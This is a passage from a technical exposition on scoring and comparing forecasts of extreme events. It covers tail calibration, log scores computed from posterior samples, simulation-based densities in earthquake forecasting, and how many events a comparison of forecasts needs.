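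The second check concerns their size. For each outcome above $t$, the analyst computes

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)},$$

which is the position of the outcome within the part of the forecast above $t$. If the forecasts are right about severity, these values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the $z_i$ approach uniformity as $t$ rises towards the largest possible outcome. In practice, the analyst plots both at several thresholds.

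In the opening example, the occurrence ratio shows how large the error is. Out of 10,000 exceedances of the original threshold, about 10 would pass 14.9, while the exponential forecast implies 0.07. At the lower level of 7.56, 1,000 exceedances would give about 10 against an implied 2.4. With 100 exceedances there would be about 1 against 0.24, too few to establish an error. The check shows the direction and size of an error more clearly than the score does, but it uses no more data.

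Both checks are necessary when the forecast changes from case to case. Allen and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who draws the rate of an exponential forecast at random, from the correct distribution but independently of the rate that governs the outcome. The forecast probability of an exceedance is then right on average at every threshold. But large outcomes occur mainly when the true rate is low, and the forecaster does not know when that is, so the forecasts understate how far outcomes will pass the threshold and the $z_i$ concentrate towards 1. Checking calibration over all outcomes cannot replace these two checks, because forecasts can pass it and still be miscalibrated in the tail.

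A forecast can also be tail calibrated without being informative. In another simulation by Allen and colleagues, with a million outcomes, a forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution, regardless of current information, passed the tail calibration checks, while a better-informed forecaster whose exponential forecasts were 1.4 times too wide failed them. To detect the uninformative forecaster, the analyst has to group the cases by the information available and repeat the checks in each group, which leaves fewer extremes for each check. The checks therefore complement a proper score, which also rewards forecasts for using information.

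Training a model on a proper score does not guarantee that it will be tail calibrated. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, fitted three kinds of model to wind speeds in the United Kingdom: simple parametric models, neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution, and generative models that produce simulated outcomes. None was tail calibrated, including the more flexible ones. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration during training made the forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but the forecasts worse overall. This trade-off arises because the models are misspecified, whereas a model that contained the true distribution could be right both in the tail and elsewhere.

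### Scores for the largest observations

A paper from March 2026 returns to the tail index itself. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid the negative theorem by changing what they score. They take the $k$ largest of $n$ observations and divide each by the next largest, the observation of rank $k+1$. For heavy-tailed data, the resulting ratios $r_1,\dots,r_k$ approximately follow a Pareto distribution, with density $\frac1\xi r^{-1-1/\xi}$ for $r\ge1$, where $\xi$ is the extreme value index. They then replace each forecast with the Pareto distribution that has its index, and compute the average score

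$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\ln\Big(\frac1\xi\,r_i^{-1-1/\xi}\Big)=-\ln\xi-\Big(1+\frac1\xi\Big)\bar L,$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean of the $\ln r_i$. Setting the slope in $\xi$ to zero gives $\xi=\bar L$. This is the Hill estimator, the classical estimate of a heavy tail's index, so the new score and the old estimator use the data in the same way.

The theorem does not apply here because every competitor is a pure Pareto distribution, which rules out mixtures that give a heavy tail a tiny weight. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger show that the average score converges to its expected value as $k$ grows, provided that $k/n$ tends to zero. The threshold then moves further into the tail as data accumulate, whereas a censored score with a fixed threshold always evaluates the same region.

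The convergence is slow. If the true index is $\xi_0$, a forecast with index $\xi$ loses an average of

$$\ln\frac{\xi}{\xi_0}+\frac{\xi_0}{\xi}-1$$

nats per observation. For a true index of 1 and a forecast of 1.2, that is 0.016 nats, or 0.8 nats over the 50 largest observations. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger tested candidates of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5 on simulated data with a true index of 1, using 100 samples for each setting. With 1,000 observations per sample, the score did not reliably pick the true index. With 100,000 it always did so for data from a Fréchet distribution, whatever the choice of $k$. For data from a Burr distribution, which approaches its Pareto limit more slowly, it did so consistently only when $k$ was a small fraction of the sample.

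Choosing $k$ is difficult because a small value leaves few data and a large one includes observations to which the Pareto approximation does not apply. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger recommend plotting the scores over a range of $k$ and trusting a ranking only where it is stable. The theory also assumes independent observations with a common heavy-tailed distribution, so it does not cover clustered events or tails with a shape parameter of zero or below. The score compares forecasts only by their tail index, so a forecast with the right shape and ten times the right scale gets the same score as the true distribution. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger also describe a version that scores each forecast's actual distribution above the threshold. It can detect the wrong scale, but it no longer isolates the tail index.

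## Numerical studies: computing the score from posterior samples

Computing a log score from posterior draws takes a few lines of code, but the code can return a badly wrong number without an error message. The risk is greatest for long test windows and outcomes far in the tail.

### Averaging without underflow

Let $\theta^1,\dots,\theta^S$ be the draws from a fit to the training data. The whole-window score takes three steps.

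1. For each draw, compute the log score $\ell_j$ of the test window: the log intensities at the events, minus the integral of the intensity, plus the log densities of the marks. Each test event joins the history once it has happened.
2. Find the largest of these scores, $a=\max_j\ell_j$.
3. Subtract $a$ from every score, average the exponentials, take the logarithm and add $a$ back:

$$\hat\ell=a+\ln\left(\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}e^{\ell_j-a}\right).$$

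For a frozen posterior, the analyst applies steps 2 and 3 to each event and silence separately and adds the results.

In exact arithmetic $a$ cancels, and $\hat\ell$ is the logarithm of the average density. A computer needs $a$ because standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about $5\times10^{-324}$, so $e^{-750}$ becomes zero. A window with 150 events at −5 nats each has a density that small, and direct averaging would give it a score of minus infinity. *Computing the posterior predictive distribution*, a page in the user's guide to the Bayesian software Stan, recommends the version with $a$, which programmers call log-sum-exp. If three draws score −1000, −1001 and −1003, the result is $-1000+\ln[(1+0.368+0.050)/3]=-1000.75$.

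Averaging the $\ell_j$ themselves lowers the score by roughly half the variance of the log density across draws, according to a series expansion by Vehtari and colleagues. The reduction is about 0.5 nats when the standard deviation is 1 and 4.5 nats when it is 3. This mistake lowers the score most for the model with the most uncertain parameters, so it can reverse a comparison.

### A finite set of draws is a forecast too

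Even the correct formula gives a biased score. The density averaged over random draws is an unbiased estimate of the predictive density, but by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is too low on average. The shortfall is about half the relative variance of the estimated density when that variance is small. More draws reduce the bias, so a model with 100 draws is at a disadvantage against one with 10,000.

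Whether this counts as an error depends on what the analyst is scoring. Suppose a forecaster publishes 1,000 draws before the test window opens and declares their equally weighted mixture to be the forecast. Each draw's density integrates to 1, so the mixture's density does too, and the mixture is a valid forecast. Its log score is exact, and the sequential guarantees for likelihood ratios apply to it. The Jensen bias is then a real loss in forecast performance from using few draws. The guarantees would not hold if the forecaster drew a new set after seeing the outcomes and kept whichever scored better.

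If the analyst presents the computed score as the score of the full posterior, it is an estimate with Monte Carlo error. People who compare models usually mean the score of the full posterior, since they aren't interested in differences caused by the random-number seed.

### Why whole-window averages fail

Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of $\ell_j$ across the draws. If the $\ell_j$ are roughly normal with mean $m$, the densities $e^{\ell_j}$ have mean $e^{m+\omega^2/2}$ and mean square $e^{2m+2\omega^2}$. The relative variance of the average of $S$ independent draws is therefore

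$$\frac{e^{\omega^2}-1}{S}.$$

| $\omega$ | Relative error with 1,000 draws | Draws needed for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 690 |
| 2 | 23% | 21,000 |
| 3 | 285% | 3.2 million |

Markov chain draws resemble their neighbours, so they are worth fewer than the same number of independent draws.

The average fails because a few draws dominate it. Half of the average density comes from draws that lie more than $\omega$ standard deviations above the mean of $\ell_j$. For $\omega=3$ these are 0.13% of all draws, and a set of 1,000 has a 26% chance of containing none. When it contains none, the estimated density averages half of the true value, so its logarithm is too low by at least 0.69 nats on average, and nothing in the output shows this error.

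To see what determines $\omega$, take a model with $k$ parameters and a roughly normal posterior from $n$ training events, and test it on $rn$ events. Measure the parameters in posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean, rotated so that they are uncorrelated. A draw is then a standard normal vector $z$, and the test score is approximately

$$\ell(z)=\text{constant}-\frac r2\,|z-\delta|^2,$$

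where $\delta$ marks the parameter values that fit the test window best. The variance across draws is

$$\omega^2=r^2\left(\frac k2+|\delta|^2\right).$$

Each extra parameter adds another way for the posterior draws to differ. More test events magnify the effect of these differences, while more training events narrow the posterior. A change in conditions between training and test makes $\delta$ larger. Without such a change, $|\delta|^2$ averages $k(1+1/r)$, which gives $\omega^2=k(r+1.5r^2)$. For a four-parameter model, $\omega$ is about 0.7 when there are a tenth as many test events as training events, and about 3.2 when there are equally many.

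At such values the normal rule is too pessimistic for a small model, because $\ell(z)$ cannot rise above its value at $z=\delta$ and so has no long upper tail. Under the quadratic approximation the averages can be worked out exactly. With $|\delta|^2$ at its typical value, the relative variance is

$$\frac1S\left\{\left[\frac{1+r}{\sqrt{1+2r}}\;e^{r/(1+2r)}\right]^k-1\right\}.$$

| Relative error with 1,000 draws | Test/training ratio 0.1 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 4 |
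|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parameters | 2% | 8% | 21% |
| 20 parameters | 7% | 374% | over 40,000% |

A Hawkes process with GPD marks and four parameters is therefore fairly safe, unlike a model with a separate hidden value for every week or region.

Agrawal and Domke (2025), in *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation*, identify the same causes: a mismatch between training and test data, the number of unknowns, and the size of the test set relative to the training set. In some of their examples the estimates are wrong by hundreds of nats even with a million samples. This is plausible under the quadratic approximation, since with 1,000 parameters and a ratio of 1, a million draws would typically give a score more than 400 nats too low. In an earlier version, *Understanding and mitigating difficulties in posterior predictive evaluation*, Agrawal and Domke (2024) report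 that the signal-to-noise ratio decays exponentially in all three factors. They propose importance sampling as a remedy, which reweights draws from a distribution tuned to the test data so that more of them land where they contribute to the average.

A quick check is the effective number of draws, $(\sum_j w_j)^2/\sum_j w_j^2$ with $w_j=e^{\ell_j-a}$. If it is 5 out of 4,000, the score is not trustworthy. A large value is weaker evidence that the score is reliable, because the parameter region that contributes most to the score may contain no draws.

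### Refitting only when the weights fail

The analyst can also divide the window into successive stretches, each with a smaller $\omega$. By the product identity for updated forecasts, the whole-window score equals the sum of the scores for the stretches if the analyst updates the posterior before each one. If a window with $\omega=3$ could be split into nine stretches with $\omega=1$ each, the relative error with 1,000 fresh draws per stretch would fall from 285% to about 12%. This would require nine model fits, while exact leave-future-out validation, which refits after every observation, may need hundreds.

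Bürkner and colleagues reduce the number of fits by reusing old draws. Suppose that the last fit used the observations up to $i^*$. A draw $\theta^j$ from that fit can represent the posterior at a later time $i$ if it carries the weight

$$w_i^j=\prod_{k=i^*+1}^{i}p(x_k\mid x_{<k},\theta^j),$$

the density that it gave to everything observed since. The next forecast density is the weighted average

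$$\frac{\sum_j w_i^j\,p(x_{i+1}\mid x_{\le i},\theta^j)}{\sum_j w_i^j}.$$

Reweighting alone does not reduce the Monte Carlo error. The numerator of each forecast is the sum of the next set of weights, so the product of the forecasts equals the plain whole-window average and has the same error. The improvement comes from smoothing the largest weights and refitting the model when the smoothing is no longer reliable.

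1. Fit the model to a minimum number of observations and score the next one directly.
2. Add that observation to the data and update the weight of every draw.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights and replace them with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve.
4. If the fitted shape is at most 0.7, use the smoothed weights to score the next observation. If it is higher, refit the model to all the data so far, reset every weight to 1 and score the next observation directly.
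5. Return to step 2 until the record ends.

Forgetting to reset the weights after a refit would count the same observations twice, once in the new posterior and once in the weights.

Steps 2 and 3 are Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which Vehtari and colleagues developed for leave-one-out validation. They fitted the Pareto curve to the largest 20% of the weights and capped extreme values. The curve's shape, which these papers call $k$, plays the same role for the weights as $\xi$ does for losses. When $k$ is below 0.5, the raw weights have a finite variance and the estimate converges quickly. Between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists, so convergence is slower. Above 1, even the mean is infinite. The threshold of 0.7 is based on theory and on experiments in which the smoothed estimates stayed accurate up to about that value.

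Bürkner and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated series of 200 observations, starting the forecasts after the first 25. They used six models, from a constant level to a quadratic trend with autocorrelation, with 100 series for each setting. One-step scores were unbiased and close to the exact ones, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 made no visible difference. The model needed refitting at no more than 3% of the observations, which cut the computing time by a factor of roughly 25 to 100. A version that starts from the full data and works backwards needed refits at up to 18% of the observations and was no more accurate. Its draws come from a posterior narrower than the target posterior, which makes extreme weights more common.

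On 98 annual water levels of Lake Huron, the exact one-step score was −93.48 and the approximate one −93.62, and the approximation needed three refits for 78 forecasts. Leave-one-out validation gave −88.9, more than 4 nats too optimistic. The algorithm was also accurate for the dates of Kyoto's cherry blossom since the ninth century, with an approximate score of −2344.9 against an exact −2345.7 and six refits for 727 forecasts. Scores for four years at a time were less precise, at −412.78 and −411.41 for Lake Huron.

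These tests may overstate how well the method works for extremes. The simulations always fitted the correct model to series in which no single observation changes the posterior much, but one extreme event can change it substantially. Suppose that 40 of 4,000 posterior draws have a GPD shape of 0.5, the rest have a shape of 0, and all have scale 1. An excess of 10 multiplies the weight of those 40 draws by 102 relative to the others, so they then carry about half of the total weight. Refitting after every exceptionally large event therefore seems prudent, whatever the diagnostic's value.

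### Densities from simulated outcomes

The calculations so far need a formula for the density under each draw. Many analysts instead simulate an outcome $X_j$ from each draw and estimate the predictive density from these outcomes. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) compares four ways of turning sampler output into a forecast.

- The mixture of parameters averages the formula density over the parameter draws, as above.
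- Kernel smoothing places a small bell curve on each simulated outcome and averages the curves.
- The Gaussian approximation fits one normal distribution to the simulated outcomes.
- The empirical distribution gives each simulated outcome equal probability. It has no density, so it works for the CRPS but not for the log score.

In their simulation, the true predictive distribution was a Student t with 14 degrees of freedom, and successive draws were correlated, as in a real Markov chain. They repeated each calculation 1,000 times and measured how much worse each approximation's average log score was than the true distribution's. The mixture needed only 50 draws to achieve a smaller median loss than kernel smoothing with 20,000. Under the CRPS it needed 150. The kernel estimate's log-score loss also varied widely between repetitions, even with large samples.

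Kernel smoothing does badly in the tails because a Gaussian kernel falls off far faster than the distribution it is meant to approximate. Among 20,000 simulated exponential excesses with scale 1, the largest will be around 10.5, and the standard bandwidth rule used by Krüger and colleagues gives kernels with a standard deviation of 0.146. An actual excess of 12 lies more than ten kernel standard deviations beyond the largest simulated value. Its correct log score is −12, but the kernel estimate is about −61. This error of 49 nats comes entirely from the smoothing and would outweigh any real difference between models. Kernels also put probability below zero, where no excess can lie, and so halve the estimated density at the threshold.

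Krüger and colleagues note that the log score under the Gaussian approximation depends on the forecast only through its mean and variance, so it ignores the shape of the tail.

Krüger and colleagues also compared the methods on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US economic growth for 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014, running 16 separate chains. The mixture's average scores varied least from chain to chain at every sample size and tended to be the best. Their proof that the mixture's log score converges to the right value covers only outcomes confined to a bounded interval, a restriction that excludes most models of extremes. They believe that weaker conditions suffice.

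Kernel estimates are still in use. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (2025), a study of future crop yields, validates its models by holding out later observations but estimates each forecast density with kernels.

### Outcomes beyond every simulation

Simulation is the only practical way to compute some forecasts. For example, the number of earthquakes in a map cell next month depends on aftershocks of aftershocks, and its distribution has no convenient formula. The natural estimate of the probability of $n$ events is the share of simulated months with $n$ events. If the actual number exceeds every simulated one, this estimate is zero and the log score is minus infinity. But zero cases in 100,000 simulations show only that the probability is probably below 0.00003, so the correct score could be −11 or −50.

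In *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025) tested how much the treatment of such cases matters. Their platform, AoyuX, forecast earthquakes in the Sichuan-Yunnan region for each of the 288 months from 2000 to 2023, using only earlier data. They compared two versions of the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, a Hawkes process in which larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. The background rate was the same everywhere in one version and varied from place to place in the other. Each monthly forecast consisted of 100,000 simulated earthquake catalogues. Li and colleagues smoothed the simulated counts with kernels that widen where the simulations are sparse, and scored the forecasts for five magnitude thresholds and six spatial resolutions, from cells of 195 square kilometres to the whole region.

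When an observed count exceeded every simulated one, they tried three treatments:

- extrapolating a power law fitted to the upper 30% of the simulated tail;
- assigning a fixed probability of $1/100{,}000^2=10^{-10}$, or −23.0 nats;
- excluding the case.

At thresholds from magnitude 3 to 4, the cumulative score differences varied markedly among the three treatments. The varying-background model's lead was usually largest under extrapolation, but at magnitude 3 it was larger under the fixed floor for four of the six spatial resolutions.

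Li and colleagues argue that this extra lead is an artefact, because the floor often applies to only one of the models. After a large earthquake, the varying-background model produced more simulations with very high counts. If one of its 100,000 simulations matches the observed count, the raw frequency gives a score of −11.5 nats. A rival with no simulation that high gets the floor of −23.0. The 11.5-nat difference then depends on a single simulation and an arbitrary floor. Exclusion removes the month from the comparison even if only one model fails to reach the count, so it selects cases by their outcomes.

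They prefer extrapolation, but their sensitivity test shows that it is fragile. In May 2008, the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake and its aftershocks raised the regional count above the count in every simulation. The table gives their results for earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above, converted to nats.

| Share of simulated tail used in the fit | Uniform background | Varying background | Lead of varying background |
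|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −35.7 | −53.9 | −18.3 |
| 20% | −41.5 | −42.4 | −0.9 |
| 30% | −44.6 | −39.8 | +4.8 |
| 40% | −37.0 | −35.2 | +1.8 |
| 50% | −28.3 | −27.9 | +0.5 |

Of the five shares, 30% gives the varying-background model its largest lead, and the two shares below 30% reverse the ranking. Li and colleagues chose 30% because it was the smallest share that gave stable results at every threshold, and they report that their main conclusions do not depend on this choice. For magnitudes 3 and 3.5, the varying-background model's cumulative lead kept growing over the years, including the months after the earthquake. The score for May 2008 alone is weak evidence about which model is better, because both models gave the observed count a probability of between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-24}$, which counts heavily against both.

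More simulations would not solve this. If a forecast is right, the outcome is just one more draw from the same distribution, and the chance that it exceeds all 100,000 simulations is at most 1 in 100,001. Over 288 months we should expect at most about 0.003 such cases for the whole region. At magnitude 3 there were at least three in 2008 alone, in May and, for one of the two models, in June and November. Li and colleagues accept that part of the problem lies in the structure of their models, which contain no information about how stress builds up on particular faults. Their figures for how often the problem occurred at higher magnitudes need careful reading. For magnitude 5 in cells of 779 square kilometres they give 49.78%, which cannot be a share of all cells in all months, because that would require more than 140,000 earthquakes of that size.

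A cleaner solution, as for forecasts with an upper endpoint, is to mix in a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution before the test begins. The share has to be tiny when there are many cells. The finest grid has about 4,000 cells, which gives 1.15 million scores over 288 months. A share of one in a million worsens the total score by at most about 1.2 nats, while a share of 1% could worsen it by more than 11,000. An analyst who needs only the sequential score can avoid the problem, because this model's intensity has a formula.

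### A better score from a worse posterior

Analysts also use held-out log scores to choose between approximate methods of sampling the posterior, assuming that the higher-scoring method approximates the exact posterior more closely. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) show in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that this assumption can be false.

One experiment fitted a straight line to 100 points, using a model that assumed constant noise although the noise grew with the predictor. It started with a nearly exact approximation to the posterior, widened it in several steps, and scored each version on 10,000 new points. The score rose as the approximation became worse. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, whereas the approximation with the best score gave −0.29 to 1.99. The second interval includes zero, so an analyst who chose by score would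 no longer conclude that the two variables were related.

Even when the model is correct, an approximation can score better than the exact posterior if there are few data. With ten training points, two of the widened approximations did so by more than the sampling error, and the score fell only with further widening. This can happen because held-out scores measure how close a forecast is to the process that generates the data, and an approximation's forecast may be closer to that process than the exact posterior's. Deshpande and colleagues suggest checking a sampler by comparing it with a long, well-tested Markov chain run or by trying it on models whose posterior has a known formula.

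Tail models can produce an extreme case of this. The earlier exponential forecast for GPD excesses with scale 1 and shape 0.2 loses about 0.02 nats per excess. If the analyst fitted it to 100 excesses with a mean of 1.25, using a vague prior, the exact posterior would put the exponential rate between 0.65 and 0.96 with 95% probability. A faulty sampler might instead return rates from a gamma distribution with shape 5 and mean 1, whose 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 2.05. Averaging the exponential distribution over those rates gives exactly a GPD with scale 1 and shape 0.2, so the faulty sampler would produce the perfect forecast.

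## Sample-size calculations and simulations: how many events a comparison needs

Even without numerical error, a log score depends on which events fall in the test window. Another window of the same length would change the difference between two forecasts' scores and might reverse their ranking. When both forecasts are constant rates, a short calculation gives the size of this variation and hence the number of events a comparison needs.

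### Telling two constant rates apart

Suppose that events follow a Poisson process with rate $a$. Forecast A gives this rate, and forecast B gives a different constant rate $b$. If $N$ events occur in a window of length $T$, A's log score minus B's is

$$D=N\ln\frac ab+(b-a)\,T.$$

Only $N$ is random here, and its mean and variance both equal $m=aT$, the expected number of events. Writing $\rho=b/a$ gives

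$$E[D]=m\,(\rho-1-\ln\rho),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(D)=m\,(\ln\rho)^2.$$

A's expected lead grows in proportion to $m$, while the standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt m$. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equal skill when the lead is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For this to happen in 80% of windows, the expected lead has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations, which requires

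$$m=2.80^2\left(\frac{\ln\rho}{\rho-1-\ln\rho}\right)^2.$$

If B's rate is twice the true one, A gains an average of 0.307 nats per expected event, and the test needs about 40 expected events. If B's rate is only 20% too high, A gains 0.018 nats per expected event, and the test needs about 830.

| Forecast B's rate | Expected events needed | Time needed at one event a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true rate | 101 | 1,010 years |
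| 1.2 times the true rate | 830 | 8,300 years |
| 1.5 times the true rate | 144 | 1,440 years |
| Twice the true rate | 40 | 400 years |
| Three times the true rate | 12 | 120 years |

For small errors, a comparison needs roughly $31/\varepsilon^2$ events, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative error in B's rate, so halving the error quadruples the number. The formula treats $N$ as normally distributed. With 40 expected events, an exact Poisson calculation gives a power of 77% instead of 80%, and the figure of 12 is only a rough guide.

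Rejecting B as the true law takes only about 13 expected events here. Showing that A has the better expected score takes more data, as in the sequential tests. The two forecasts have the same expected score when the true rate is $(b-a)/\ln(b/a)$, which is $1.44a$ if B's rate $b$ is double A's rate $a$, so the data must rule out every rate above $1.44a$, not just $2a$.

Detecting differences in tail shape requires still more data. In the earlier example, an exponential forecast scored on average 0.023 nats per exceedance worse than the true GPD with shape 0.2. The score difference has a standard deviation of 0.33 nats per exceedance, so the same calculation gives about 1,560 exceedances.

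### Windows without events

If $N=0$, the score difference is $(b-a)T$, and the forecast with the lower rate wins. When rates vary over time, the forecast with the lower total rate wins, because the score of an empty window is minus the forecast's total rate over that window. If the true rate implies two expected events, the window is empty with probability $e^{-2}=13.5\%$, and a forecast that ruled out events then beats the true rate by 2 nats.

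A wrong forecast can outscore a forecast of the true rate more often if its error is smaller. With two events expected, a forecast of half the true rate scores better than the true rate when the window contains zero or one event, which happens 41% of the time. A forecast of twice the true rate scores better when there are three or more events, which happens 32% of the time.

Counting how many windows each forecast wins makes this worse. Suppose each window has 0.5 expected events, so that 61% are empty. A forecast of half the true rate then beats a forecast of the true rate in most windows, because it scores 0.25 nats higher in every empty one. It scores 0.44 nats lower in a window with one event, and the gap is larger in windows with several, so the true rate has the higher total score on average. Analysts should therefore add up the score differences instead of counting wins.

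### Why days are not a sample size

The Poisson calculation assumes independent events, but clustered events carry less information about the rate. In a long record from a Hawkes process, the variance of the event count is $1/(1-\kappa)^2$ times its mean. With $\kappa=0.5$ this factor is 4, so telling the average rate from one twice as high takes 160 expected events instead of 40. With $\kappa=0.8$ it takes 1,000. (These figures are for forecasts that ignore the clustering. A forecast that follows it can explain part of the variation.)

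Brehmer and colleagues found a similar loss of power in simulations of spatial events. They drew 20 independent patterns of about 23 points each and tested two imperfect forecasts against each other, one close to the true intensity and one with the wrong shape. Over 500 repetitions, the test favored the closer forecast 96% of the time when the points within each pattern were independent, but only 72% and 68% of the time for two kinds of clustered pattern with about the same intensity. With 50 patterns instead of 20, the figures for the clustered patterns rose to 99% and 94%.

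A single crisis can also decide the total. Suppose that 25 of 40 events belong to one financial crisis, and that forecast A gains 0.4 nats on each of them but loses 0.4 nats on each of the other 15. A finishes 4 nats ahead only because of that crisis. The 25 events are closer to one observation than to 25 as evidence of how the forecasts handle crises.

Clustering can be hard to detect in a short record. After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, seismologists debated whether the world's largest earthquakes cluster in time, and two studies concluded that a Poisson process could explain the record. In *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, Dimer de Oliveira (2018) used simulations to estimate how often statistical tests would detect real clustering. He simulated 110-year records in which events occurred only during 15-year active periods. About three such periods began per century,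 with four events per decade in each, so a record held about 13 events on average.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the times between events rejected the Poisson process in about 40% of 10,000 simulated records with strong clustering, and a test on event counts rejected it in about 20%. A test on the time spanned by several successive events rejected it in 70% to 80%, but that test used a known Poisson rate, which a real analyst would have to estimate. The simulated process is deliberately artificial, and Dimer de Oliveira does not claim that large earthquakes really cluster. Still, if a test misses strong clustering more than half the time, a non-significant result is weak evidence of independence, and an analyst who relies on it may overstate the effective sample size.

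Lengthening the test window brings in more events, but the process may change in that time, for example because new instruments record smaller earthquakes or new rules alter a market. The average score then mixes different conditions. If the record is fixed, a longer test window also leaves less training data. A model with $k$ parameters fitted to $n$ independent events loses roughly $k/(2n)$ nats per test event through estimation error. With a 60-event record, a four-parameter model loses about 0.05 nats per test event if 40 events are used for training and 20 for testing, and about 0.10 nats if the split is reversed. The larger loss is more than five times the loss from a rate that is 20% too high. The larger test set therefore gives a more precise estimate of the score, but for a worse-fitted model. Refitting as the test proceeds, as in leave-future-out validation, reduces this loss but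 makes the scores harder to analyse.

A longer test period does not help much if the forecasts hardly differ. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) tested the very similar magnitude distributions of several forecasts for Italy on periods from 5 to 57 years and rejected none of them. The forecasts differed most in where they expected earthquakes, and the test of their spatial distributions was the most helpful for finding their weaknesses.

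### The Diebold–Mariano test with few events

The usual test of equal skill requires neither forecast to be true. Diebold and Mariano proposed it in 1995. The analyst cuts the test window into $n$ equal periods, such as weeks, and computes the score difference $d_t$ for each. The test statistic is

$$\frac{\sqrt n\;\bar d}{\hat s},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\hat s^2$ estimates its long-run variance. This is the variance of $d_t$ plus twice its covariances with later periods, so it allows for scores that depend on recent ones. The test rejects equal skill at the 5% level if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

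Block methods deal with dependence more directly. The analyst adds up the score differences within blocks, such as years, that are longer than a typical cluster, and treats the block totals as the observations, so the sample size is the number of blocks. A block bootstrap resamples whole blocks with replacement and builds an interval from the spread of the resampled totals.

Both approaches rely on averages becoming normally distributed in large samples. For timed events, the total is a sum of a random number of terms. Brehmer and colleagues explain that, as the window grows, the number of events per unit time must then approach a constant, and the score differences must satisfy a central limit theorem. A window with five events can be far from meeting either requirement.

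The test can also fail because of its variance estimate. In a window without events, the log scores of two constant-rate forecasts differ by the same amount in every period, so $\hat s$ is zero and the test statistic is undefined. If the 1% forecast's weekly lead over the 2% forecast varied slightly, with a mean of 0.010 nats and a standard deviation of 0.003, 50 weeks without an event would give a statistic of about 24. The test would then favor the lower forecast with near certainty, even though no event had occurred that could count against it.

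The problem remains even with a few events. Suppose the true weekly chance is 1.44%, so that the 1% and 2% forecasts have equal expected scores. Ten years of weeks then contain 7.5 events on average. The test favours the 1% forecast if three or fewer events occur, which has a probability of about 6%, and the 2% forecast if at least 15 occur, which has a probability of about 1%. Both probabilities should be 2.5%. The test is biased towards the lower forecast because a low event count both increases that forecast's lead and reduces the estimated variance.

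*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for interval forecasts, which score well when they are narrow and badly when the outcome falls outside them. If each period has a probability $p$ of such a miss, a record of $T$ periods contains none with probability $(1-p)^T$, and the result of the Diebold–Mariano test then depends only on the intervals' widths. The paper also shows that when few misses are expected, every valid test has almost no power, so the extra rejections of the Diebold–Mariano test are errors. In one simulation with 250 periods, fewer than 0.1% of samples would have had no misses, yet the test favoured the narrower interval in 12% of all samples, because a handful of misses was too few to estimate the variance reliably.

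Heavy tails cause a different failure, because the normal approximation requires score differences with a finite variance. The log score difference between an exponential forecast and a GPD forecast with positive shape grows in proportion to the excess, so its variance is infinite if the true shape is 0.5 or more. The difference between two GPD forecasts with positive shapes grows only with the logarithm of the excess, so its variance is finite. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) finds that when the variance is infinite, a nominal 5% test can reject a true hypothesis of equal skill up to 70% of the time. It proposes taking the critical values from subsamples of the record instead of the normal distribution. In an application to risk forecasts for emerging-market currencies, simple rolling-window forecasts were no longer found inferior to more elaborate models under the corrected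 test.

With blocks, one dominant crisis has the opposite effect. Suppose that one of 20 yearly totals is $x$ and the others are zero. The mean and its standard error are both $x/20$, so the test statistic is exactly 1, however large $x$ is. A block bootstrap would leave out the crisis year in 36% of its resamples, include it once in 38% and include it several times in the rest. Its interval would mostly reflect how often the resampling drew that year. The data would still contain only one crisis whatever the block length.

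Lerch and colleagues showed in simulations that using tail-weighted scores does not remove the need for events. An analyst who wants to check the result after every event needs a test that is valid at any stopping time.

### Simulations with rare yes-or-no events

Serafini and colleagues calculated how often a comparison of rare-event forecasts reaches any conclusion. They divided a region into 10,000 cells, each with the same small chance of an earthquake. One forecast gave each cell a probability of 0.001, and the other gave it a third of that. Because both forecasts are constant across cells, the score difference depends only on how many cells had an earthquake. An exact binomial interval for the true probability therefore converts into an interval for the expected score difference. They preferred a forecast only if every value in that interval favoured it.

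| True probability | Log score prefers the true forecast | Log score prefers the wrong forecast | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (10 events expected) | 30.3% | 0.05% | 69.6% |
| 0.00033 (3.3 events expected) | 15.5% | under 0.01% | 84.5% |

The intervals rarely favoured the wrong forecast, but they usually favoured neither, even though one forecast probability was three times the other. This is consistent with the Poisson formula, by which distinguishing the true rate from one a third as high takes about 51 expected events; here there were 10. When the higher probability was true, the Brier score favoured it in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than the log score did, because the Brier score penalises forecasts close to zero less heavily.

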